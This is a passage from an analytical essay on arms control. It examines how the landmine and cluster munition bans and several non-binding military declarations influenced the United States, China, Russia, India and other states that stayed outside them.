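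Profit explains very little of this. Varda and Popadić note that a mine costs between 3 and 30 dollars and that Britain and France, both large producers, joined the ban. They argue instead that whether a state joined depended on whether it could do without mines. This fits the great powers well enough, but it is hard to test, because any state that stayed out can be said to have needed its mines. It is also harder to square with Greece and Turkey. Velin expected neither to sign in 1997, and Turkey complained at Oslo that the text ignored its security needs. Yet the two rivals became parties on the same day in September 2003. They still had a border to defend, but each now knew that the other was giving up its mines too, a bargain that India and Pakistan never made.

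### What the non-parties did next

The United States last used anti-personnel mines on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War. Its aircraft and artillery scattered about 118,000 mines in Iraq and Kuwait, about 28,000 of them anti-personnel and the rest anti-vehicle. The only recorded use between then and 2021 was a single mine in Afghanistan in 2002. Just Security's *Undermining Norms*, a 2021 article by the political scientists Naomi Egel and Adam Bower, says the country had not sold or transferred any anti-personnel mines since 1992. It stopped producing them in 1997, according to *The Work of the Mine Ban Treaty Is Unfinished* (2024) by CNA, an American defence research organisation. Clinton said in 1997 that the military had destroyed 1.5 million long-lasting mines and would destroy another 1.5 million by 1999, apart from those for Korea. By 2014 the stockpile was about three million.

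China pledged in April 1996 not to export mines that did not meet the amended CCW protocol. In 2014 it told the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the main coalition of campaign groups, that it had five million anti-personnel mines. The coalition had put the figure at 110 million, and ICBL (2016) called the change a great reduction. Part of the reduction may be real, but the older figure was an outside estimate and the newer one was the government's own statement, so nobody can tell how many mines China destroyed and how many it never had.

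Russia's record is worse. It stopped exporting certain types of mine in December 1994, and declared in 2010 that it had destroyed ten million mines, including anti-personnel ones. But its forces laid mines in both wars in Chechnya, the second of which began in 1999, after the treaty had entered into force. India and Pakistan also mined their border during the standoff that began in December 2001, and India alone laid about two million mines. The ban did not stop these three governments, which had not joined it, from using mines openly when they thought they needed them.

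The market for mines changed much more. More than fifty states had produced anti-personnel mines before the treaty. By 2020 the campaign's annual survey listed twelve, and several of those had no active production lines. Open trade between governments had nearly disappeared, leaving small and mostly illicit transfers. By 2021 the treaty had 164 parties, none of which could lawfully buy mines, so exporters had few customers left. Egel and Bower wrote that year that Myanmar's government was the only one still actively using mines, though armed groups elsewhere also used them.

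The amended CCW protocol may partly explain why the powers outside the ban cut back on landmines. All the major non-parties named here eventually joined the protocol, and it gave them a reason to stop exporting and start scrapping mines that failed its standards. China's export pledge refers to the protocol and predates the Ottawa process. But the protocol cannot easily explain the decline in use and production of mines that met its standards, including the American ones.

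### American policy from 1998 to 2020

When Clinton refused to sign the treaty in 1997, he told the Pentagon to find alternatives so that it could stop using anti-personnel mines outside Korea by 2003, and to have replacements ready for Korea by 2006. In 1998 he directed that the United States would sign by 2006 if the Pentagon fielded suitable alternatives to its anti-personnel mines and mixed systems. The Pentagon, which wanted to keep the mines, would largely judge whether that condition had been met. Axworthy had already predicted that Clinton's measures would eventually bring American practice into line with the treaty.

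In February 2004, George W. Bush abandoned the plan to join the treaty. Under his policy, the United States would stop using "persistent" mines, which remain live indefinitely, after 2010, but could keep using mines that destroy or deactivate themselves, anywhere and with no end date. On anti-personnel mines, this was a clear step away from the treaty. But the policy also gave up persistent anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty does not cover. It followed the reasoning of the CCW protocol, which American negotiators had always preferred, that the problem is mines left behind after a war.

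The United States came closest to joining the mine ban treaty under Barack Obama. His administration's first review, in 2009, kept the Bush policy, but after protests it began another. In 2010, 68 senators endorsed the idea of joining, one more than ratification would have needed, but Obama never submitted the treaty to the Senate. In June 2014 his administration announced that it would no longer produce or acquire anti-personnel mines, and in September that it would not use them outside the Korean peninsula. The Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines* adds that the government promised to destroy stocks not needed for Korea, to avoid helping others break the treaty outside Korea, and to work towards joining.

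The remaining exception was narrower than it sounded, because by then the minefields in and near the demilitarized zone belonged to South Korea. The Stimson Center concludes that these minefields do not prevent the United States from joining the treaty. That conclusion may be hasty, because an American general would command South Korean troops in a war and the treaty forbids its parties to assist anyone in laying mines. Canada addressed a similar problem when it ratified the treaty, declaring that merely taking part in a UN operation with an ally that used mines would not count as assistance. It is doubtful that such a declaration could cover commanding the soldiers who lay the mines.

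On 31 January 2020 the Trump administration cancelled the Obama policy, which the White House said could put American forces "at a severe disadvantage". On paper, this undid most of the restrictions of the previous two decades. Commanders could now use self-destructing mines anywhere in the world, and the decision passed from the president, who had held it since 1996, to the generals and admirals in charge of each region. The new policy limited use to major contingencies and "exceptional circumstances", but when reporters asked for an example, a Pentagon official replied that war is exceptional.

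American practice hardly changed after the announcement. Egel and Bower found no sign that American forces had used anti-personnel mines since then, and the relevant budget for 2021 contained no money to buy any. The existing mines depend on batteries that the military cannot replace, so the stock was wearing out. But in August 2020 the Pentagon told Congress that it planned new munitions that would include anti-personnel mines. In April 2021 the Biden administration indicated that it would keep the Trump policy, was criticized, and announced a review within days. This record covers only a year and a half, during which American forces fought no large ground battle where they would have wanted mines.

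### Did the ban restrain the United States?

Bower makes the fullest case that the Mine Ban Treaty influenced states outside it. In his 2012 thesis, *Norm development without the great powers*, and the 2017 book that grew out of it, he asks whether a strict treaty that some states have not joined can shape conduct more than a weaker one that everybody joins. The book compares the Mine Ban Treaty with the statute of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities. Bower examines how governments acted, and how they justified their actions, once each treaty was in place. He concludes that several non-parties partly adopted the mine ban and accepted a complete prohibition as an eventual goal, while others tried to narrow it through rival legal rules.

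His result for the court was weaker. According to E-IR's *Review* of the book, Bower found that non-parties had adapted to the court in some ways without fully accepting its norms. He attributes this partly to the loss of sovereignty involved. Under the mine ban a government gives up one weapon, but the court may put its officials and soldiers on trial. A government can also comply with the mine ban by doing nothing, while the court depends on states for resources and much of its enforcement, so a powerful state can obstruct it more easily.

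*Entrapping Gulliver* (Bower, 2020) traces 25 years of US landmine policy to show what Bower calls rhetorical entrapment, in which campaigners use a government's own words to press it to change its conduct. American officials said that they cared about civilian victims and that their self-destructing mines were not to blame. Campaigners and sympathetic members of Congress answered with evidence of the harm and asked why the United States would not join the ban. To deflect criticism, each administration conceded a little more of the argument, and the concessions led to money for alternatives and changes in doctrine and purchasing. On Bower's account, the military had effectively abandoned anti-personnel mines by the time Obama announced his policy.

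The 2020 reversal was evidence against this account. Bower had argued that the Trump administration would leave the Obama policy in place because mines had become so marginal to the military, and he acknowledged the mistake in the Just Security article. But he and Egel pointed out that the administration conducted its review in secret, finished it in 2018 and did not announce the result until 2020, which they interpreted as fear of a public outcry. That is plausible, but a new defense secretary also took office in between, and slow announcements are fairly common.

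The main rival explanation is that mines had lost their value to the United States. Its army expected to move fast and attack, and minefields hinder an advance. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump expansion of U.S. land mine use may cause more civilian casualties* (2020), an opinion piece, says that many commanders were reluctant to use them in the Gulf War. Good Authority's *The Trump administration approved the U.S. use of land mines* says they feared killing their own troops. It also cites a 1996 Red Cross study that found no conflict in which mines had played a major role in the outcome. But the Red Cross was campaigning for a ban at the time, and Heritage cites studies by NATO and the US National Research Council that found mines still essential. Still, some of the dates favour the rival explanation. The last large American use and the last exports came at least five years before the treaty,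 although the campaign against mines was already under way when Congress stopped exports in 1992.

The later wars do not settle the matter either. American forces had self-destructing mines in stock during two decades of war in Afghanistan and many years in Iraq but did not use them, even though US policy from 2004 to 2014 allowed them to do so anywhere. However, they were mostly fighting insurgents who lived among civilians, in places where American soldiers patrolled on foot, so mines would have been a poor weapon even without a ban. Allies such as Britain and Canada had joined the treaty and could not have helped lay mines, which gave commanders another reason not to use them. Internal orders or legal advice might show which reason mattered most, but little of this material is public.

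The best evidence for the norm is the Pentagon's spending on alternatives to landmines, which had exceeded two billion dollars since the late 1990s, according to Egel and Bower. Armies do not usually spend that much to replace something they have no use for, so the military evidently still wanted to block ground and slow attackers. Until 2020, however, every replacement under development needed a soldier to set it off, a treaty requirement that a purely military design would not have needed to meet. The ban therefore seems to have influenced which weapons the United States built, even if it had little to do with the mines left unused in Iraq. It did not change the plan for Korea, where the Pentagon saw the clearest need for mines and every administration from Clinton's to Trump's kept the right to use them.

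## 2006 to 2021: the cluster munitions ban, allies and manufacturers

After the landmine ban, many of the same campaigners turned to a weapon that armies valued more. A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or artillery shell that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosive submunitions over a wide area. One shell can hit a column of vehicles, so a small force needs fewer guns and aircraft to take on a larger one. In the Arms Control Association's *107 Countries Approve Cluster Munitions Treaty*, the Danish ambassador Bent Wigotski, a delegate to the talks, called any comparison with the landmine ban misleading. He said cluster munitions made up a very significant part of some countries' firepower.

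The submunitions hit soldiers and civilians, and those that fail to explode lie on the ground like mines. Manufacturers put the failure rate at 2% to 5%, but clearance teams often find 10% to 30%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress. Mud, trees and the age of the munitions make failures more likely. In the first three weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British forces used almost 13,000 cluster munitions containing up to two million submunitions. A 2% failure rate would have left up to 40,000 live duds, and a 10% rate up to 200,000. In 2006 Israel left almost a million unexploded submunitions in southern Lebanon. It fired most of the cluster munitions it used there in the last three days of the war, after a ceasefire deal.

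### From Oslo to Dublin

Despite the outcry over the war in Lebanon, Russia, the United States and some other CCW parties refused to speed up the CCW's work on cluster munitions. At the end of 2006 Norway announced that it would lead separate talks, which became known as the Oslo process. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) singles out four features of the process: a goal that states accepted in advance, a deadline, voting, and a place for campaigners.

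The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Final Document* (2008) records how the ban was negotiated. In a non-binding declaration in Oslo in February 2007, the participating states promised to conclude a treaty by 2008 banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". To vote in Dublin, a government first had to endorse a second non-binding declaration, issued in Wellington, which repeated that aim and accepted an existing draft as the starting point. In Dublin 107 states took part, and another 20, including Turkey, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia, observed without a vote. The conference president had to seek general agreement first, but a two-thirds majority of those voting could settle a dispute. The Cluster Munition Coalition, the main alliance of campaign groups, also attended as an observer. Branislav Kapetanovic, a Serbian deminer who had lost his arms and legs to a submunition,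 spoke for it at the opening.

Most of this came from the Ottawa process, but the phrase "unacceptable harm" was a useful addition. It postponed the argument about which weapons to ban, so governments that hoped to keep some of theirs, including Britain, could join the talks. On 28 May 2008, two days before the conference formally adopted the treaty, Prime Minister Gordon Brown told his delegates to support a ban on every cluster bomb in British service.

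Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that some norms gain support because great powers oppose them. Their opposition leaves room for other governments to lead, and campaigners can win those governments over with praise. This fits Britain fairly well, since one of its diplomats said the government wanted to be "in front of the international movement". But by then Britain had secured a clause protecting its operations with American forces.

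The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans using, making, stockpiling and transferring the weapons, and gives each party eight years to destroy its stocks. It exempts a munition only if it contains fewer than ten submunitions, each of which weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to find and hit a single target, and can both destroy and deactivate itself electronically. A German artillery shell with two submunitions qualified, but no American weapon did, according to most experts. The exemption had a clear basis, because a shell that targets two vehicles does not scatter explosives across a field.

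The treaty opened for signature in December 2008, and 94 states signed at once, including 18 members of NATO. It entered into force in August 2010.

### The objectors and their rival treaty

The US defense secretary, Robert Gates, explained the American refusal in a September 2008 letter to a senator, quoted in the Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* (2010). He wrote that cluster munitions were integral to American and allied operations, that no substitute existed, and that some alternatives could cause more damage. Leaked talking points from the US State Department (2008) explained the last claim by saying that without cluster munitions, American forces might have to fire many times more ordinary shells at the same target. That argument is plausible for a tank column in open country but much less persuasive for a town, and it leaves out the harm from submunitions that fail to explode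 on impact. Cost mattered too, since the Pentagon held more than five million cluster munitions and estimated that destroying them would cost 2.2 billion dollars.

Russia and China gave a less detailed public explanation. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) reports that both said they could not afford to replace all their submunitions with "smart" ones. Its source is a 2006 article, which predates the Oslo process and so explains their reluctance to modernise better than their refusal to join the ban. Both preferred to negotiate in the CCW, as did India, Israel and Pakistan.

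So did the United States. It argued that states outside the ban held about 90% of the world's cluster munitions, and that a milder rule would protect more people if those states accepted it than a strict one they ignored. Human Rights Watch replied that nobody could know the percentage, because most governments had not disclosed their stocks. The CCW draft that the United States backed in 2011 would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. It would have allowed newer ones with a safeguard against duds, and given states up to 12 years to stop using the rest.

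The draft, by the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2011), did not change the obligations of parties to the Dublin treaty. But about fifty states, most of them supporters of the ban, objected that a new treaty permitting cluster munitions would make their use respectable again. The talks collapsed that November. This time the consensus rule let the weapon's opponents block a text that the United States wanted. This was a real loss for them, since the protocol would have outlawed more than two million old American munitions, by the US government's count.

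### What an officer may do beside American forces

Early drafts of the Dublin treaty repeated the landmine treaty's ban on assisting anyone with a prohibited act. American allies feared that their soldiers could face prosecution for joining operations in which US forces used cluster munitions. The United States stayed away from the conference but sent its views to more than 100 governments. During the conference, a State Department official, Stephen Mull, warned that the treaty could stop American ships from delivering disaster relief, because the ships carried cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch replied in *US Efforts Weaken Cluster Ban Treaty* (2008) that nearly identical wording in the landmine treaty had not affected American relief work in 11 years.

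The warning about relief was probably exaggerated, but the allies' worry about joint combat was reasonable. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2008) listed Britain, Japan, Australia and Canada among the states pushing hardest for a clause on interoperability, along with Denmark, France, Germany and the Netherlands. The resulting Article 21 lets a party's forces take part in operations with non-parties that might use cluster munitions, despite the treaty's general prohibitions. The party still may not use, acquire, stockpile or transfer the weapons itself, or expressly request their use where the choice of munition is "within its exclusive control".

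A British or German officer serving in an American-led headquarters is allowed to help plan an offensive in which American units are likely to use cluster munitions. If her troops come under attack, she may ask for American air support and leave the choice of bomb to the Americans. But she may not order her own gunners to fire cluster shells, or ask the Americans for cluster bombs when the choice of munition is hers alone.

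The treaty is less clear about whether an officer from a member state may recommend cluster bombs to an American commander who makes the final decision, or refuel the aircraft carrying them. Human Rights Watch argued that Article 21 permits joint operations but leaves the ban on assistance intact. Its researcher Bonnie Docherty warned in Common Dreams (2009) that a looser reading would let a party "load and prime the gun" for an ally. The wording favours the looser reading, because Article 21 overrides the general prohibitions, including the ban on assistance, and does not list assistance among the acts that remain forbidden. But the same article obliges governments to make their "best efforts" to discourage non-parties from using cluster munitions. The British government must therefore urge the United States not to use them, even though a British officer's call for air support could lead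 to their use.

Allies also disagreed about American stockpiles on their soil, since the treaty says only that a party may not stockpile the weapons "itself". On 3 June 2008 a British foreign office minister said the United States could not keep cluster munitions on British territory after the eight-year deadline. Two days later a defence minister said the treaty did not prevent the United States from keeping them there, but that Britain would discuss the future of the stocks with the Americans. Wigotski said Denmark saw no reason in the treaty to support their removal, and the Dutch were still studying the question.

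The United States agreed to withdraw its cluster munitions from British territory. British ministers told parliament that it had declared the weapons surplus to its needs and would remove them from Britain by the end of 2010 and from the Indian Ocean base of Diego Garcia by the end of 2013. By calling the weapons surplus, the Americans avoided conceding that the treaty required anything of them. Germany did not secure a similar withdrawal, and some of the American cluster shells sent to Ukraine in 2023 passed through the country.

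### American promises and exports

The United States began trying to reduce duds before the Oslo process. In 2001 the defense secretary, William Cohen, ordered that submunitions that came up for a production decision from 2005 onwards fail less than 1% of the time. Manufacturers struggled to meet this standard at an acceptable price. The Cluster Munition Monitor found that the United States had apparently made only two types since 2005, one of them under a waiver.

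Gates went further on 19 June 2008, three weeks after the Dublin conference. Under his policy, American forces would use no cluster munitions after 2018 that left more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. Until then, they needed a top regional commander's approval to use less reliable types. The policy would have affected almost the whole arsenal. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon, which releases submunitions that detect vehicles, was one of the few types that might have met the limit, and it made up about one in 1,800 of the cluster munitions the Pentagon listed in 2004. But each military service would have checked its own weapons' failure rates, according to a leaked cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*.

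Fox News' *Pentagon to Change Cluster Bomb Policy Amid Pressure* linked the decision to growing international pressure. The timing supports this, since the State Department said the policy followed a year-long review, which would have begun a few months after the Oslo declaration. Because of the policy, the army decided in December 2008 to stop buying a guided rocket whose submunitions failed up to 5% of the time, and it later bought a warhead that scatters metal fragments instead of submunitions.

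In December 2007 Congress banned the sale or transfer of nearly all cluster munitions to other countries for a year, and it has renewed the restriction since. Exports are allowed only if the weapon has a dud rate of no more than 1% and the buyer agrees to use it only against clearly defined military targets and away from civilians. This ended exports of most American types, but the Sensor Fuzed Weapon remained eligible. In 2008 the United States announced plans to sell 510 of these weapons to India for up to 355 million dollars.

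Their manufacturer, Textron, needed such customers because the Pentagon had placed its last order in the 2007 budget. Saudi Arabia was another buyer, and the coalition it led in Yemen used the weapon from 2015. Investigators there found submunitions that had neither exploded nor destroyed themselves. In May 2016 the White House blocked further transfers of cluster bombs to Saudi Arabia. Three months later Textron, the last American company making cluster munitions, announced that it would stop, citing falling orders and the difficulty of getting political approval for foreign sales.

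Investors had also put pressure on Textron. Belgium banned investment in makers of cluster munitions in 2007, and Norway's state pension fund announced in early 2009 that it had excluded Textron. Other banks and pension funds kept similar exclusion lists. But Textron kept making the weapon for seven years after Norway's decision and blamed lost export sales when it stopped, so the exclusion lists probably mattered less. Textron also made Cessna aircraft and Bell helicopters, and could give up a small, controversial product line fairly cheaply. The Pentagon later found another supplier. Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) mentions a reported deal worth at least 210 million dollars with an Israeli state-owned manufacturer.

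On 30 November 2017, thirteen months before the 1% limit was to take effect, the Pentagon removed the deadline. Commanders could use the old weapons in extreme situations until enough replacements were available, though new purchases still had to meet the 1% standard or have advanced safeguards. The deputy defense secretary, Patrick Shanahan, said that adversaries had developed ways to limit American power, and he later cited a possible war with North Korea. In the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, an analyst defended the change as a stopgap that avoided a "self-imposed capability gap". The 2008 promise had no legal force, and the Pentagon dropped it when keeping it would have meant giving up most of the military's stock.

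### Users outside the treaty

Other non-parties went on using cluster munitions in war. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Cluster Use Alleged; U.S. Clarifies Policy* covers accusations that Russia used them in its 2008 war in Georgia, weeks after governments adopted the Dublin text. Both sides used them in eastern Ukraine from 2014. Syrian government forces used them repeatedly from 2012, and Russia joined the Syrian air campaign in 2015. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Quarter of Global Cluster Munitions Victims Are in Syria* dates the last documented attack there to March 2021, but notes that later ones may have gone unreported. Russia denied using the weapons. The denials suggest that it saw some harm in admitting their use, but evidently not enough to stop the attacks.

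Saudi Arabia yielded slightly more. Britain, by then a party to the treaty, had pressed its ally about reports that it was using British-made cluster bombs in Yemen. In December 2016 Saudi Arabia admitted using the bombs, which Britain had sold it in the 1980s, and promised to stop using them. But two months later researchers documented a coalition attack with Brazilian-made cluster rockets.

The parties' record is much better. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) finds no confirmed use by any party since 2008, although Lithuania left the treaty in 2025. The Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) reports that the parties have destroyed all their stocks, which contained 179 million submunitions, about a quarter of the number the United States held in 2004. Production outside the treaty barely changed. According to UN News (2025), 18 countries have stopped making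 cluster munitions, and all of them except Argentina are parties. The landmine ban, by contrast, coincided with a near-collapse of the trade in mines, even among states that rejected the ban.

### How far the ban restrained the United States

American conduct changed, but some of the change came too early for the ban to have caused it. Cohen's standard dates from 2001, and the last large-scale American use was in Iraq in 2003. The 2008 policy and the withdrawal from British territory fit the ban's timing much better. The first export restriction came during the Oslo process, but the war in Lebanon had also given Congress a reason to act.

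It is hard to find a case in which American commanders wanted cluster munitions and went without. After 2003 they mostly fought insurgents, and they had far more precision-guided weapons than in 1991, when such weapons made up about a tenth of the munitions used. They used cluster munitions at least once more, in December 2009, when a cruise missile carrying 166 submunitions hit an alleged al-Qaeda camp in Yemen. Amnesty International counted 55 dead, 41 of them civilians. American officials told the New York Times that only cruise missiles were available because the CIA's armed drones were busy in Pakistan. The often-repeated official statement that the United States had not used cluster munitions since 2003 dates from May 2008, before this attack.

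The available records show that officials took the ban seriously, mainly as a problem for their alliances. The leaked cables are about protecting joint operations and defending the American position. None shows a commander giving up a strike because of the norm. Gates's policy was meant to reduce harm to civilians, but it also described cluster munitions as "legitimate weapons with clear military utility".

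Domestic law and politics did the most to limit the United States. Congress cut off most exports, and the White House blocked sales to Saudi Arabia shortly before Textron closed the last American production line. Allies got the weapons off British territory, but Article 21 removed most of their leverage over joint operations. Investors added some pressure on Textron, which was already losing sales. Russia and Syria faced much less of this pressure because neither had an independent legislature that could block a purchase, and few of the allies they fought beside had joined the ban.

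## 2002 to 2022: non-binding declarations the great powers joined or refused

Great powers have endorsed several international declarations on military conduct that, unlike the landmine and cluster munition bans, are non-binding. Four of them cover ballistic missiles, private military companies, schools in wartime and the bombing of towns. The United States endorsed all four, China, Russia and India endorsed one each, and Israel endorsed none.

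| Declaration | Endorsing states | Drafting forum | Strength of wording | Endorsed by, of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Code of Conduct (ballistic missiles), 2002 | 145 | Talks that began in a missile export-control group and then widened | "Maximum possible restraint", annual reports, notice of launches | United States, Russia, India (2016) |
| Montreux Document (private military companies), 2008 | 61 | 17 governments, convened by Switzerland and the Red Cross | Restates existing law and lists optional good practices | United States, China |
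| Safe Schools Declaration, 2015 | 123 | Open consultations led by Norway | Use guidelines "as far as possible and appropriate" | United States (2025) |
| Declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, 2022 | 89 in 2025 | Open consultations led by Ireland | Restrict or refrain from use "as appropriate" | United States |

### Missiles and private contractors

The Hague Code grew out of talks in the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinate their missile technology exports. Governments that endorse it promise "maximum possible restraint" in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. They also report on their programmes every year and tell each other about launches in advance. An archived US government page, *Hague Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, called these commitments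 "modest".

They were especially modest for the United States and Russia, which had agreed in 1988 to notify each other of launches. India had something to gain from endorsing the Code. It did so in June 2016, the same month it completed its entry into the export-control group, according to the Arms Control Association's *India Joins Ballistic Missile Initiatives* (2016). India was also seeking admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which controls nuclear exports, and domain-b's *India accedes to ballistic missile code ahead of NSG entry bid* (2016) presented the endorsement as proof that India qualified.

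China took part in discussions on the draft Code but did not endorse it. In 2004 it said the talks had left some of its concerns unresolved, without saying which. Bondaz, Liu and Maitre (2021), in *The Hague Code of Conduct and China*, trace the refusal mainly to secrecy. China publishes the conditions under which it would use nuclear weapons, but keeps the number and features of its missiles secret, partly to protect a smaller arsenal. They add that China avoids mentioning the Code because it has no strong argument against such an undemanding text. China voted for UN resolutions supporting the Code until 2008 and has abstained since 2010.

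China's refusal proved useful to it in July 2026, when it fired a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific. China warned several governments beforehand, but the United States complained that the notice came only hours ahead and contained too little detail. According to nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), the United States and forty other countries then called for at least 24 hours' notice and pointed to the Code as one way to give it. The Chinese ambassador replied that neither the Code nor China's own voluntary notices bound China. The Code sets no clear deadline for notices, so endorsing it would not have settled the dispute, but it would have made the Code harder for China to dismiss.

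The Montreux Document is the only one of the four that China endorsed. It covers companies that guard convoys, maintain weapons or hold prisoners for governments at war. Switzerland and the Red Cross began the talks in 2006 with a small group that included the United States, China, and two countries where many such companies worked, Iraq and Afghanistan. *The Montreux Document* (ICRC, 2009) first restates the law that already applies to these companies and the states that hire them, and says that it creates no new obligations. A second part lists good practices, such as licensing companies and checking their records, and invites governments to adopt those they "consider appropriate".

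The United States could endorse the Montreux Document without changing any contracts. The participants adopted it by consensus, and the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Montreux Document* now reports 61 supporting states. To join, a state only has to send a short diplomatic note, for which DCAF, a Geneva foundation that works on the governance of armed forces, offers a template. Russia, India and Israel did not take part in the drafting and have not joined.

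### Schools and the objection to going beyond the law

The laws of war do not always forbid soldiers to occupy a school, even though this can make the school a target and end the children's lessons. The Global Coalition to Protect Education from Attack (GCPEA), an alliance of campaign groups and international organisations, led the drafting of guidelines to discourage the practice. Norway then proposed the Safe Schools Declaration, through which governments could adopt the guidelines.

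*Reflections from the Safe Schools Declaration process for future international political commitments* (Minor, 2019) describes how some governments resisted the declaration. In March 2015 Germany circulated a rival text that merely commended the guidelines and dropped almost every other promise. Russia and Denmark supported its wording. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea also sided with Germany, mainly because they did not want commitments "beyond existing law". Some governments disliked endorsing a document that campaigners had written. Norway rejected the German text but softened its own, replacing a promise to "adopt and implement" the guidelines with one to "use" them as far as possible and appropriate. Only 37 states endorsed the declaration that May. Germany, Britain, France and Canada later endorsed the same text.

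The United States took longer. It spoke against the guidelines in 2017 and blocked a mention of the declaration in a UN resolution in 2018, according to GCPEA's *United States of America*. By 2020 it was willing to accept such a mention, since the declaration required nothing of states that had not endorsed it. Russia, Egypt and Iran were among the states that wanted the mention removed, because governments had not negotiated the declaration at the UN. In 2021 American diplomats told the coalition that they did not want the United States to be grouped with China and Russia as states that had not endorsed the declaration, but that they expected legal objections from the Defense Department.

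The United States finally endorsed the Safe Schools Declaration on 16 January 2025, four days before President Biden left office. Human Rights Watch (2025) welcomed the decision but noted that American policy already supported the declaration's main elements. For example, the military listed schools among the places it would not strike unless an enemy was using them. America's main military allies had already endorsed the declaration. China, Russia, India and Israel are not on the list of endorsing states in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Safe Schools Declaration*.

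### How the sentence on explosive weapons changed

The 2022 declaration dealt more directly with how armies fight from day to day. Armies may lawfully fire artillery or drop bombs in a town if they aim at a military target and do not expect excessive harm to civilians. Even lawful attacks can kill many people and cut off a city's water or electricity. In 2019, Ireland began consultations in Geneva on a text that would ask armies to do more than the law requires. The main dispute was over paragraph 3.3, which changed as follows.

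- In March 2020, governments would have promised to avoid civilian harm by restricting the use of explosive weapons "with wide area effects" in populated areas, if those effects extended beyond the immediate area of the target.
- In January 2021, the restriction applied when the effects "may be expected to extend" beyond the target.
- In March 2022, the promise was to "restrict or refrain from" using explosive weapons in populated areas, and the reference to wide area effects had gone.
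- In the final text of June 2022, armed forces would help avoid civilian harm by "restricting or refraining as appropriate" from such use, when they could expect it to harm civilians or civilian property.

A weapon has wide area effects if its blast is large, it is inaccurate or it delivers several munitions at once. Human Rights Watch (2022) wanted to restore the phrase "wide area effects" and commit governments to "avoid" using such weapons in towns, which would have made commanders justify any exception. The final wording covers both hand grenades and one-tonne bombs, but lets each government decide what is appropriate for either. The Independent called it "significantly watered down" from the first drafts.

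The United States had wanted to remove the restriction altogether. In its comments on the March 2020 draft, it wrote that it could not join an initiative that sought to "stigmatize" explosive weapons, which it considered legitimate (United States, 2020). It proposed replacing most references to explosive weapons with "urban warfare" and promising only to "mitigate" civilian harm, since armies cannot always avoid it. It also argued that a large weapon might sometimes harm fewer civilians than many smaller ones used over a longer period. That may be true of some attacks, but it is a reason to allow exceptions rather than drop the restriction.

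Several allies shared these objections. Britain called the word "restricting" unacceptably prescriptive, according to the Explosive Weapons Monitor's *United Kingdom*. Belgium, Canada, Colombia, France and Lithuania wanted the declaration to cover only "indiscriminate use". Reaching Critical Will's *Report on the March 2021 consultations on a political declaration* pointed out that this would have added nothing to the law, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks.

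American policy did not change much when Biden took office in January 2021. At the talks that March, his diplomats still argued that paragraph 3.3 went beyond the law, and they opposed any mechanism to review how governments carried out their promises. The International Network on Explosive Weapons, the campaign coalition that followed the talks, records that they backed a French proposal to delete "wide area effects" from the whole text, saying the phrase would exclude improvised bombs.

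The United States got only part of what it wanted. Explosive weapons stayed in the title, and the restriction stayed in paragraph 3.3. But the final text let governments judge when to apply the restriction, created no legal duties and did not require them to report on their progress. *States agree to final text of political declaration* (Varella, 2022) lists the United States among the governments that supported the text on 17 June 2022. *Explosive Weapons Declaration Endorsed* (Arms Control Association, 2022) reports that the United States and 23 other NATO members were among the 82 states that endorsed the declaration in Dublin that November.

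The softer wording probably mattered most, since the United States had opposed the earlier drafts under two presidents. The Pentagon was also preparing its own plan to reduce civilian harm, published in August 2022, so endorsing the declaration required little beyond what it already intended to do. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave Western governments another reason to endorse the text. At the Dublin conference, the United Kingdom condemned Russia's attacks on Ukrainian towns.

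Russia had an obvious reason to stay out, since it was shelling and bombing those towns at the time. In 2020 it had also objected to citing the Safe Schools Declaration because that declaration came from outside the UN, as this text did. Israel took part in the talks and argued that much of the harm in cities comes from armed groups that fight among civilians. Critics of its operations in Gaza could have cited the final text as another standard. India's reasons are less clear, but it had preferred to deal with landmines and cluster munitions through the consensus-based CCW.

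China is the hardest case to explain. The Explosive Weapons Monitor's *China* records that the country joined the negotiations, proposed changes and thanked the Irish chairman for confirming that the text added no legal obligations. At the UN Security Council in 2023, China called on warring parties to refrain from using explosive weapons in densely populated areas, in blunter terms than anything in paragraph 3.3. It was therefore willing to state the principle to others, but not to accept a text under which it would review its own army's policies. At a follow-up conference in 2024, it spoke of balancing humanitarian concerns against security needs.

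### What endorsement changed

The best evidence on the 2022 declaration is *An Assessment of Implementation of the Political Declaration on Explosive Weapons* (Boillot, 2025). Boillot works for Article 36, a British group that campaigned for the declaration, but found that clear changes to military policy "remain limited". Only 32 of the 89 endorsing states answered the survey behind the review, and those with something to report were probably more likely to answer.

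Nearly all of them had named an official to handle the subject, and most had circulated the text within government. Many cited manuals and training on the laws of war that did not mention the declaration. Japan said its existing rules were sufficient. The Netherlands no longer uses unguided bombs and keeps a database of its strikes, but Boillot links these changes to earlier civilian deaths, including those from a 2015 Dutch air strike on Hawija, Iraq.

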